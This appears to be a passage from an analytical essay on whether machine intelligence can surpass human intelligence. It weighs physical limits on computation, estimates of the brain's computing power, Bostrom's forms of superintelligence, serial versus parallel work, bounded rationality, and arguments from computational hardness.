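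The rate also limits how much a person can learn. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store up to 5 × 10^14 bits, assuming 5 bits each, so a person would need more than 10,000 such lifetimes to fill them. The calculation leaves out anything the brain learns without conscious perception. Zheng and Meister argue that this adds little, but that is the weakest step in their argument.

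### Griffiths's three limitations

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that limits on people's time, computation and communication explain what human intelligence is like.

A human life contains less than a million hours of experience, and people have far less time than that to learn some things. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to see them. So people must learn from little data, which is possible only if they start with useful expectations about the world. Griffiths calls these expectations inductive biases and thinks evolution supplied many of them.

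Each person also has one brain with a fixed amount of processing power. According to Griffiths, this is why people divide problems into parts. Any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that a machine stores them in a huge table. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves, fit in a short booklet, and use intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths concludes that such goals are a response to limited computation and that a machine with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end.

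Finally, nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Speech, at 150 words a minute, is a slow substitute, so people teach, write, specialise and build institutions that outlast them. Griffiths remarks that an intelligent machine that was destroyed would lose much less if it had already sent its experience to another copy.

Machines escape most of these limits, although not always completely:

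| Limit | Human figure | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of signals | 75 metres a second or slower | Relaxed, up to the speed of light |
| Speed of parts | A few spikes a second in the cortex | Relaxed, to billions of switches a second |
| Working memory | About four to seven items | Relaxed, at a cost in hardware |
| Behavioural throughput | About 10 bits a second | Relaxed, except when a person has to follow |
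| Power | 20 watts | Relaxed, but electricity and cooling cost money |
| Size | What fits in a skull | Absent, though signals take longer to cross a larger machine |
| Length of life | Under a million hours | Absent, since a copy can continue |
| Communication | About 150 spoken words a minute | Absent between copies, shared when talking to people |

The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that, counting each token as a word, saying them all would take someone more than 5,000 years of nonstop speech. But a machine can't learn from data that nobody has collected. In fields such as cosmology and particle physics, where observations are scarce, Griffiths expects machines to need some of people's skill at learning from little data. A space probe with a small power supply and a slow radio link would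 face all three human limitations at once.

Griffiths's account weakens one reason for expecting a ceiling. If human intelligence is an adaptation to a short life, a single brain and slow speech, there is no reason to expect a machine without those constraints to stop at the same level. However, he predicts a "different flavor" of intelligence and doesn't claim that removing a limit always makes a mind better. GPT-3 could use 400 billion tokens of data, but it also needed that much to learn things that people pick up from far less.

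### Limits that apply to every computer

The physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0, so that two possible states become one. The basic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference between them must survive somewhere else, usually as heat, the random motion of nearby molecules. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, according to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), so a 20-watt brain could erase and rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second.

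Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do every calculation in reversible steps, where the earlier state can always be recovered, so the limit would not apply. But real computers make errors, and correcting an error erases information.

The speed of light sets another limit. In a processor that takes three billion steps a second, light can travel only 10 centimetres per step. Signals between distant parts of a large machine therefore take many steps to arrive, so adding hardware helps most with problems that divide into independent pieces.

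In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) calculated the most that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could compute. Quantum mechanics requires a system with average energy E to take at least πħ/(2E) seconds to move from one state to a clearly different one, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. Splitting the work among many parts doesn't change the total, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly. Converting a kilogram entirely into energy yields about 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on a memory of about 2 × 10^31 bits.

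This computer would be impractical. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd calculates that removing its errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. He also gives a less extreme figure for ordinary matter, a kilogram of which has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second.

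### How far the brain is from these limits

To compare a brain with Lloyd's figures, we need an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point.

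One of Carlsmith's methods starts from models of a single neuron and scales them up to 10^11 neurons. The simplest model does one operation every 10 milliseconds, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. A model that reproduces realistic spike patterns needs 13 operations a millisecond, which gives about 10^15. A more detailed model of the neuron's electrical currents needs 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond, which gives about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

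At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a low-precision operation erases about ten bits, so Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 600,000 times the brain's figure.

| System | Operations per second | Compared with the brain |
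|---|---|---|
| Brain, by Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 1 |
| 20 watts at Landauer's limit | 6 × 10^20 | 600,000 |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter, by Lloyd's estimate | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| 1 kg converted into energy, by Lloyd's bound | 5 × 10^50 | 5 × 10^35 |

The second row is the most useful. Lloyd counts elementary logical steps, and a floating-point operation takes many of those, so the figures in the last two rows should be a few orders of magnitude lower. Heat is a more serious problem. If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased even one bit at body temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so almost every step would have to be reversible.

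How close the brain is to Landauer's limit depends on where it falls in Carlsmith's range. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would be only 6,000 times below the limit. At 10^21, it would slightly exceed the limit as Forethought calculates it, and Carlsmith uses a similar comparison to argue that a requirement that high is unlikely.

The larger omission is software. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but it was not as intelligent as a person. Carlsmith says his figures assume suitable software, which may be very hard to create. They also assume enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy, and they leave out the computation needed for training. One image-recognition network used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but a billion times as many in training. The estimate is also for imitating a brain,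 and a machine that works differently might need more or less computation.

### Estimates of the room that remains

Forethought tries to include software by measuring progress in effective compute. If a better training method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen by a factor of ten. The note estimates how many such factors remain:

- Chips: about two within the current technology and about six in total before Landauer's limit, starting from roughly 10^13 operations per joule. Reversible computing might allow more.
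- Production: about five with solar power collected on Earth, and nine more if people could capture all the Sun's energy.
- Software: about twelve.

The brain's 20-watt limit barely applies to machines. Forethought estimates that AI chips account for 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity use, or roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts, which is enough to run 150 to 500 million brains.

The software estimate starts with a person's lifetime of learning, which Forethought puts at 10^24 operations. The note assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, a guess made before any model of that name existed. If each operation were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person, a gap of five factors of ten. The estimate adds another four to ten for improving on people, based on arguments that brains get little focused study, that their data could be much better, and that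 evolution searches blindly. The total is nine to fifteen factors of ten, with a midpoint of twelve.

These numbers are much less certain than their precision suggests. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and its companion paper *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives thirteen factors for software instead of twelve. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the figure of four to ten in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, but they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers" of their model. Landauer's limit is a result in physics, but no comparable result sets a limit on training efficiency. The software estimate also isn't independent evidence that machines can surpass people, because it assumes that learning methods can be far better than the brain's.

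Even a trillionfold improvement would be a cut in costs, and we can't infer from it how much better a machine would think if its builders spent the savings on more training.

### Must the limits be far above us?

Walsh accepts that the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine are likely to be much higher than the biological limits on a brain. But he points out that limits can also emerge in complex systems. His example is Dunbar's number, which comes from a correlation between the brain size of primates and the size of their social groups. It implies that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, so Walsh won't assume that its limits lie far above the human level.

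*Plenty of Room Above Us* makes the usual argument that human intelligence is an accident of evolution and "not a natural plateau". Slow neurons, a limited food supply and the width of the pelvis determined how large and fast the brain could become. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a 20-watt organ built under those constraints had reached the highest intelligence possible. People with brains of similar size and power consumption also differ considerably in ability, so at least the typical person can't be at the limit.

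Evolution sometimes comes close to a physical limit. The light-sensitive rod cells of the human eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. So the fact that an organ evolved doesn't show that it could be much better. The stronger argument is that we know what restricted the brain, and engineers can relax most of those restrictions.

Walsh's example also partly weakens his argument. If Dunbar's number rises with brain size, a larger brain should have a higher limit, so the example gives no reason to expect a limit that stays fixed as hardware improves.

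*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests judging our intelligence on an absolute scale, from zero to what is physically possible, instead of against other animals. We can use physics to calculate the maximum number of operations per second, and people are far below it. We can't yet calculate a maximum for intelligence, so Walsh's possibility remains open. But a limit close to the human level would probably have to come from the problems themselves, which might be almost as hard for a mind with better hardware.

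## Would thinking about more things, faster, amount to greater intelligence?

Many people who expect machines to surpass us reason roughly like this:

1. Human thought is limited in speed, in how much a person can consider at once, and in memory.
2. A machine could have more of each.
3. More of each would let it solve problems that people cannot.
4. So the machine would exceed people.

The brain's known limits make the first premise hard to deny, and no law of physics rules out a machine with more speed, breadth and memory. The third premise is plainly true of problems that people fail to solve only because they run out of time. It is much less clear that these advantages would let a machine do anything a patient person could not eventually do.

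### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to becoming a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. Bostrom also has the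 slower emulation watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (A fall of one metre would actually seem to last about 75 minutes.)

To a faster mind, work in the outside world would seem to go proportionally more slowly. At 10,000 times human speed, waiting a week for a cell culture to grow would feel like 190 years. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the main limit on the development of civilisation. If he is right, faster minds would speed up almost everything, but they would help much less in fields that depend on slow experiments.

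A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current system across many very general fields (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, so existing organisations don't qualify (AISafety.info, *Are corporations superintelligent*). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

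Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to define. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which nearly repeats the term. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it.

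He also claims that each form could in time develop the technology to create the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called this conclusion odd, giving vastly speeded-up intelligence as his example. The disagreement depends on whether human-like minds can work out how to build a better kind of mind. Extra speed would help them do it sooner, but only if they could do it at all.

### A month of work by 1,000 copies

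Suppose a machine can do everything a good researcher does, but 50 times faster, and its owner runs 1,000 copies for a month. Each copy does 50 months of work. Together they do about 4,200 person-years of work, which would take 1,000 human researchers more than four years.

However, no single line of thought has advanced by more than about 4.2 years. If a proof would take one mathematician ten years because each step depends on the one before, the copies won't finish it by the end of the month, even if there are a million of them. The table shows how many times faster the copies would finish different kinds of work than one person would.

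| Task | 1,000 copies at human speed | One copy, 50 times faster | 1,000 copies, 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 1,000 separate sets of accounts | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| A calculation in which every step needs the previous result | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Waiting for a cell culture to grow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most projects mix these kinds of work. Suppose that 1 per cent of a 4,200-year project must be done in sequence. That is 42 years of work, which takes ten months at 50 times human speed. The 1,000 copies finish the rest in one month, so the project takes eleven months. Doubling the number of copies would save only two weeks, whereas doubling their speed would save more than five months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the sequential part of a job limits how much extra workers can speed it up.

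*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people can fill in different squares independently, while a hard one requires a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much work in total as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more solvers.

Under their formal definition, a problem is parallel if a reasonable number of workers can keep the number of successive rounds of work growing very slowly as the problem gets larger. The rounds may grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and the number of workers no faster than a power of the size itself. Addition is parallel. To add 1,024 numbers, 512 people can each add a pair, then half of them can add pairs of results, and so on, which takes ten rounds. A list twice as long needs twice as many people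 but only one more round.

Liu and colleagues contrast this with Rule 110, a grid in which eight simple rules determine each row of black and white cells from the row above. A team can divide up the cells within a row, but it has to finish row 999 before it starts row 1,000, and nobody knows a general shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting moving bodies, planning sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial. Their argument relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that inherently serial problems exist. They also acknowledge that the claim concerns the hardest cases. Most cases in practice might divide well, and an approximate answer is often enough.

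Experiments with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step, give some evidence about ordinary work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same total computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. A single agent can refer to its entire history, while team members have to compress what they know into messages. Each team member also had a smaller share of the computation, so the results show the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computation. Extra agents with their own computation might do better.

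*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, because it can work on the parts one after another. A group of people may benefit from different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. Copies of a single mind lack this variety at first. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of thinking of an idea, at least one almost certainly will, whereas 1,000 copies that all think alike have only a 1 per cent chance between them.

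### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh objects that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Adapting Vinge's example, he says that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes Steven Pinker's remark that processing power is not "pixie dust". Human intelligence, he adds, depends on years of experience and training, which faster processing may not be able to replace.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies that nobody has tested what a dog could learn from thousands of years of lessons. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and people whom teachers had given up on have learned complex behaviour through longer training and different methods. He therefore suggests that such a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by saying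 that some people missing most of their brain have had nearly normal mental abilities. His source is a 2007 report on a French office worker whose skull was largely full of fluid. The man had a job and a family, but his IQ was 75. The case shows how well a human brain can adapt, but it is weak evidence about what a dog's brain could do.

Yampolskiy also points out that most IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. Speed does help, but only on questions that the person could eventually answer. His other example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if sped up enough. Here speed does create a new practical ability, but only because somebody has written a program that recognises speech. A dog may have nothing comparable for chess. Vinge made a similar concession in 1993, writing that a dog's mind might produce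 something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

Walsh seems to be right that speed is not enough for every mind. But the machine in the original argument already has human abilities, and a person with another thousand years to think could do a great deal. Volume and speed can be enough to beat people, as they were in experiments on persuasion. The dog example is a better objection to the idea that speed would produce abilities that people lack.

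### Holding more in mind at once

The argument is stronger for breadth, because some connections are visible only to someone who knows all the relevant facts. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, while others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of researchers paid almost no attention to each other's work. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support.

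Imagine a field with a million papers and 10,000 specialists, each of whom has read a different hundred. Together they have read every paper, but each can compare only the 4,950 pairs among their own hundred. The specialists can therefore compare about 50 million of the 500 billion possible pairs, or one in 10,000. A single system that remembered the entire field could compare any two papers, though it would still have to find the useful pairs among an enormous number of useless ones.

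In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argues that adding scientists doesn't bring a proportional increase in important science, mainly because attention is limited. Researchers can read only so many papers a year, and they mostly read a few well-known authors. If so, a mind that could read everything might help more than thousands of additional scientists. Another commenter, who has worked on graphene, thinks the problems have become harder. The early experiments were fairly simple, but later ones required stacks of extremely thin sheets with wires in exact positions, a difficulty that wider reading would do less to solve.

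Sometimes examining only some of the causes of an outcome reveals nothing about it. Suppose that three gene variants each occur independently in half the population, and that people become ill if they have exactly one of the variants or all three. Half of the people become ill whether or not they have any given variant, and looking at two variants together is no more informative. But anyone who looks at all three can predict the illness perfectly. Most people can keep three variants in mind, but a similar rule with ten would exceed their working memory. The example is artificial, since real causes usually leave some trace when we examine them separately.

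A single system could also combine expertise that is now divided among many people. Suppose a company asks a chemist, a lawyer and a tax adviser about a new factory. The chemist recommends a solvent without knowing that it requires a permit. The lawyer knows about the permit but not that waiting for it will move the costs into a different tax year. They will discover the problem only if somebody asks the right question. An adviser who knew all three fields might notice it immediately.

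People can't copy skills from one brain to another, but Yampolskiy argues in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that an AI could in principle acquire the abilities of many separate programs. He thinks a system combining everything machines could do in 2020 would have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole".

### What humanity can already do with notes, organisations and computers

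One reply is that people already get around the limits of a single brain by writing things down, forming organisations and using computers. In 1993 Vinge thought that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

The claim that some connections can't be found by looking at part of the data at a time seems wrong if the researcher can take notes. In the gene example, she could write each patient's variants on a card, sort the cards into eight piles, one for each combination, and count the sick patients in each pile. She would never have to think about more than one card at a time. With ten variants, she would need 1,024 piles. More working memory would speed this up, but it wouldn't let her discover anything she couldn't discover with enough cards and time.

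This assumes that she knows which variants to examine. With 1,000 candidates, there are about 166 million possible groups of three, and checking one a minute would take more than 300 years. A computer could check them all quickly, but larger groups soon become too numerous even for that. If the data contain no errors, a much better method is to treat each patient as an equation and solve for the variants that matter. It works just as well for ten variants as for three. A researcher who thought of it would beat a much faster rival who checked every group, so breadth and speed are sometimes less valuable than a good idea.

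Organisations have more knowledge than any individual, but they are slow to combine it. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as any other person, but the company's collective thinking went into its procedures months or years earlier. Organisations also have to train each new employee. Yampolskiy points out that no person could learn a task that took more than 120 years to learn, even if a much faster computer could learn it in seconds. An institution could keep records of earlier attempts, but each new employee would still have to absorb them within one lifetime.

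Computers don't have this problem, but using them as evidence for human abilities partly concedes the original argument. If a program finds a pattern that no person could have found in time, humanity gains that knowledge because a machine could consider more things, faster. Yampolskiy lists several tasks that programs could do by 2020 but that he thinks unaided people could not learn, including predicting a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the back of the eye.

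The argument therefore gives good reason to think a machine could surpass individuals, and groups whose members have to explain everything to one another in words, but weaker reason to think it could surpass humanity as a whole. To do that, it would have to find valuable connections that millions of specialists with search engines and ordinary software would miss, and nobody knows how many such connections there are.

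## Does bounded rationality hold machines to the human level?

In most situations, neither people nor machines have enough time, information and computing power to find the best possible course of action, so both rely on shortcuts. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called decision-making under these conditions bounded rationality. Machines can consider more things than people can, and faster, but some sceptics infer that they will be only somewhat better than us, because the same kinds of problems will defeat them when made slightly harder.

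### Good enough

In the 1930s Simon studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. Two agencies shared the job and agreed about its aims, but they argued constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play leaders. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) recalls wondering why they didn't follow his economics books and shift money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Nobody could measure how much good a dollar did, and a faster thinker would have had the same trouble.

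In classical economics, a rational person knows every option, knows or calculates what would follow from each, is certain how much they will value the results, and compares all the results on one scale. Simon proposed a less demanding procedure, which he called satisficing. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is high enough. The seller's standard rises if good offers are common and falls if they are rare. The seller never has to calculate whether waiting another week would be worthwhile, which might be harder than the original decision.

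Chess players do something similar. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal ways for both sides to play eight moves each. He tried out a satisficing method on two positions, looking for a line that led to a clearly won position and then checking whether the opponent could avoid it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines for each of the two.

Machines satisfice too, since optimising in the real world is impossible "with or without computers", as Simon (1996) writes in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. One kind of program simplifies a problem until it can calculate the exact optimum, which may not be the optimum for the real problem. Another kind keeps more of the real detail and searches by rules of thumb until it finds an acceptable answer. Simon's theory therefore covers machines as well as people, but it doesn't imply that they have the same limits. He expected the best advice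 on business decisions to change as computers became more powerful.

### Checking 138 beliefs

An ideal reasoner would never hold contradictory beliefs. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak calculates what it would take to check beliefs for contradictions with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for a set of basic claims.

Suppose someone believes that Ann is at work whenever the shop is open, that the shop is open, and that Ann is not at work. These beliefs involve two basic claims, "the shop is open" and "Ann is at work", so their truth table has four rows. No row makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent.

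Every additional independent claim doubles the number of rows in the truth table. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton and that has been running since the big bang. He assumes the universe is 20 billion years old, which gives the computer time to check just under 2 × 10^41 rows. That is just enough for a table of 137 claims, which has about 1.7 × 10^41 rows, but not for one of 138, which has about 3.5 × 10^41. On the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, the computer would have almost a third less time but could still finish a table of 136 claims.

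People hold far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimates that an adult has 100,000 items of general knowledge and two million memories of particular events.

He also points out that standard models of rationality have an even harder requirement, that an ideal reasoner can tell whether any given conclusion follows from any given premises, including premises about "all" and "some". The logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always do this, so no computer, however large, could be an ideal reasoner.

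Cherniak concludes that any real mind must use methods that are quick but sometimes wrong. He also finds some human failings useful. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a perfectly logical person with two contradictory beliefs could end up believing everything. Real people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and don't draw every conclusion, which stops a contradiction from affecting all their other beliefs.

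Checking beliefs for consistency is usually easier than the truth table suggests. We can see that the beliefs about Ann conflict without writing out all four rows. If the shop is open, she must be at work, and that contradicts the third belief. Computer programs use similar steps to avoid checking most of the table. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, notes that such programs can solve planning problems with millions of true-or-false variables. Cherniak's figures therefore rule out checking beliefs by brute force, but they don't limit a mind to 137 beliefs. The ideal reasoner is still out of reach, because nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible set of beliefs.

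### What extra speed buys

The work of planning also grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. With b options at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. A planner that can examine N sequences can therefore look log N / log b steps ahead, and one that is k times faster can look log k / log b steps further.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Making a program a million times faster lets it look ahead only 3.9 more moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

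| Options per step | Extra steps if 1,000 times faster | If a million times faster | If a trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 39.9 |

The bottom row also applies to truth tables. A computer a million times faster than Cherniak's could check only 20 more claims.

The other way to look further ahead is to consider fewer options, which programmers call pruning. Once a chess program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. At best, this reduces 35 options per move to the equivalent of about 6, the square root of 35, without changing the program's choice. A program that can examine a billion sequences looks 5.8 moves ahead with 35 options per move and 11.6 with 6. Without pruning, it would have to be about 700 million times faster to look that far. Pruning also doubles the number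 of moves that each later gain in speed adds.

Simon's method pruned much more heavily. Examining 100 lines out of 10^24 is like considering only 1.3 options at each move. Pruning this heavily is risky because the player may never consider the best move.

Extra speed therefore helps little against exponential growth, but a machine could also surpass people by judging better which options to ignore. The formula does not limit how good that judgement can be.

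### Only somewhat better?

Gwern reconstructs the sceptical argument from essays by the writer Ramez Naam and by Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. In a shortened form, it runs:

1. Most important tasks belong to classes of problem that rapidly become harder as they get larger.
2. Any mind can therefore solve only small cases of them.
3. So the best mind will solve cases only slightly larger than other minds can.
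4. Solving slightly larger cases brings slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.
5. So machines that surpass people will make little difference.

According to this argument, machines will perform better than people, but only by a small margin that will have little value.

Naam applies this argument to machines that design other machines. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the machine itself. Gwern objects that this can't be literally right, because the machine could copy itself. He thinks Naam may mean that each further gain in intelligence requires more computation than the last. But then progress stops only if the supply of computation is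 fixed.

Keith Adams, an engineer who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory from its beginnings in 2013, gives a recent version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He complains that debates about superintelligence rely on a word without a technical definition, whereas computer scientists can define hardness precisely. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to decide whether a list of cities can be visited in a round trip shorter than, say, 1,000 kilometres. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but no known method of finding one is sure to stay fast as the list grows.

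This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems whose answers are easy to check. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Adams expects hard problems to limit machines in every direction, as they limit people.

He is probably right that machines will be limited, but he doesn't estimate how high the limit is. Gwern illustrates the problem with a story about two worms, each with 302 neurons. One argues that solving mazes is exponentially hard, so a worm with 1,000 neurons would do hardly any better and would need much more food. The worm's reasoning is as good as the sceptics', yet people, with 86 billion neurons, are far more capable than worms. An argument that works equally well at every level of intelligence can't show that machines must stop at the human level.

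### Hard problems with easy cases

When computer scientists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no method can solve every case exactly without the time growing unmanageably as the cases get larger. Many cases that people care about are much easier. For example, mathematicians have found the shortest route for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. Myhrvold predicted that hard mathematical problems would keep people in work, and mentioned chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI so far. Gwern remarks that these games are computationally hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold means, yet machines play both better than any person.

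Naam's main example was chemistry, including protein folding, which can be exponentially hard to calculate from first principles. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It did this by learning patterns from proteins whose shapes were already known, without solving the general problem.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection, that hardness results leave open whether someone can solve a particular case by noticing a regularity in it, or avoid having to solve it at all. In the comments, the post's author gives the example of computer processors, which engineers can design even though trying designs at random would never produce one. The author does expect some codes to remain unbreakable even for a superintelligence. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are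 hard, so a code-breaker can't hope that only the worst cases are hard.

A machine may also do well without finding the exact answer. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was known by 2007 to be within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. An error of that size would add less than half a kilometre to a 1,000-kilometre delivery route. But good approximations also help the sceptics, because if people can find a nearly perfect answer too, a machine can beat them only slightly.

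Changing the problem is sometimes easier than making the machine more capable. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can use data from laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

Theoretical hardness is still a decent guide in practice. As a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* notes, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests. The commenter recommends asking how hard it is to find an approximate answer in an average case. That is a better question for the sceptics too, but a general answer is much harder to prove.

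### The same walls at different distances

Complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, leaving out the speed of any particular machine. Two minds can therefore face the same exponential growth and still differ enormously in what they can do in a given time. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says the limits on fast methods would plausibly apply to brains as well as computers. Aaronson writes that, to defeat us, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

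Walsh points out that no increase in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy similarly replies that a machine doesn't have to solve such problems to count as superintelligent. But in earlier work he argued that better solutions to the hardest problems would come only from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". Pruning is a counterexample, at least in chess, where a better method can be worth more than a million-fold increase in speed.

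The claim that a small margin brings small rewards is also doubtful, particularly in contests. A player who wins 55 per cent of games against a rival, with no draws, will win 59 per cent of five-game matches, 84 per cent of 101-game matches and 99.9 per cent of 1,001-game matches. The advantage is much larger in Gwern's own example. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, it would have won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

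Markets, wars and elections are contests too, and being slightly better at each of many decisions can be enough to win them. Most useful work isn't a contest, though. A medical program that is right 1 per cent more often than doctors helps about one more patient in a hundred. That may be well worth having, but it doesn't add up to near-certain success in treating disease.

### The best use of limited resources

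Human shortcuts look like defects compared with ideal rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead proposed a standard that a real system could meet. A program is bounded optimal for a particular machine and environment if no other program that the machine could run would produce better results there on average.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a letter arrives every half-second. A quick program reads an address in a tenth of a second and is right 90 per cent of the time. A careful one takes a second and is right 99 per cent of the time. If these are the only programs available, the quick one is bounded optimal, because the careful one can't keep up. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program takes half a second and becomes the better choice. So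 which program is bounded optimal depends on the machine.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). Their method starts with the problem a mental process solves and assumptions about which operations a brain can perform and how much time and other resources each one uses. The researcher then works out which strategy has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the resources it is expected to use, compares that strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

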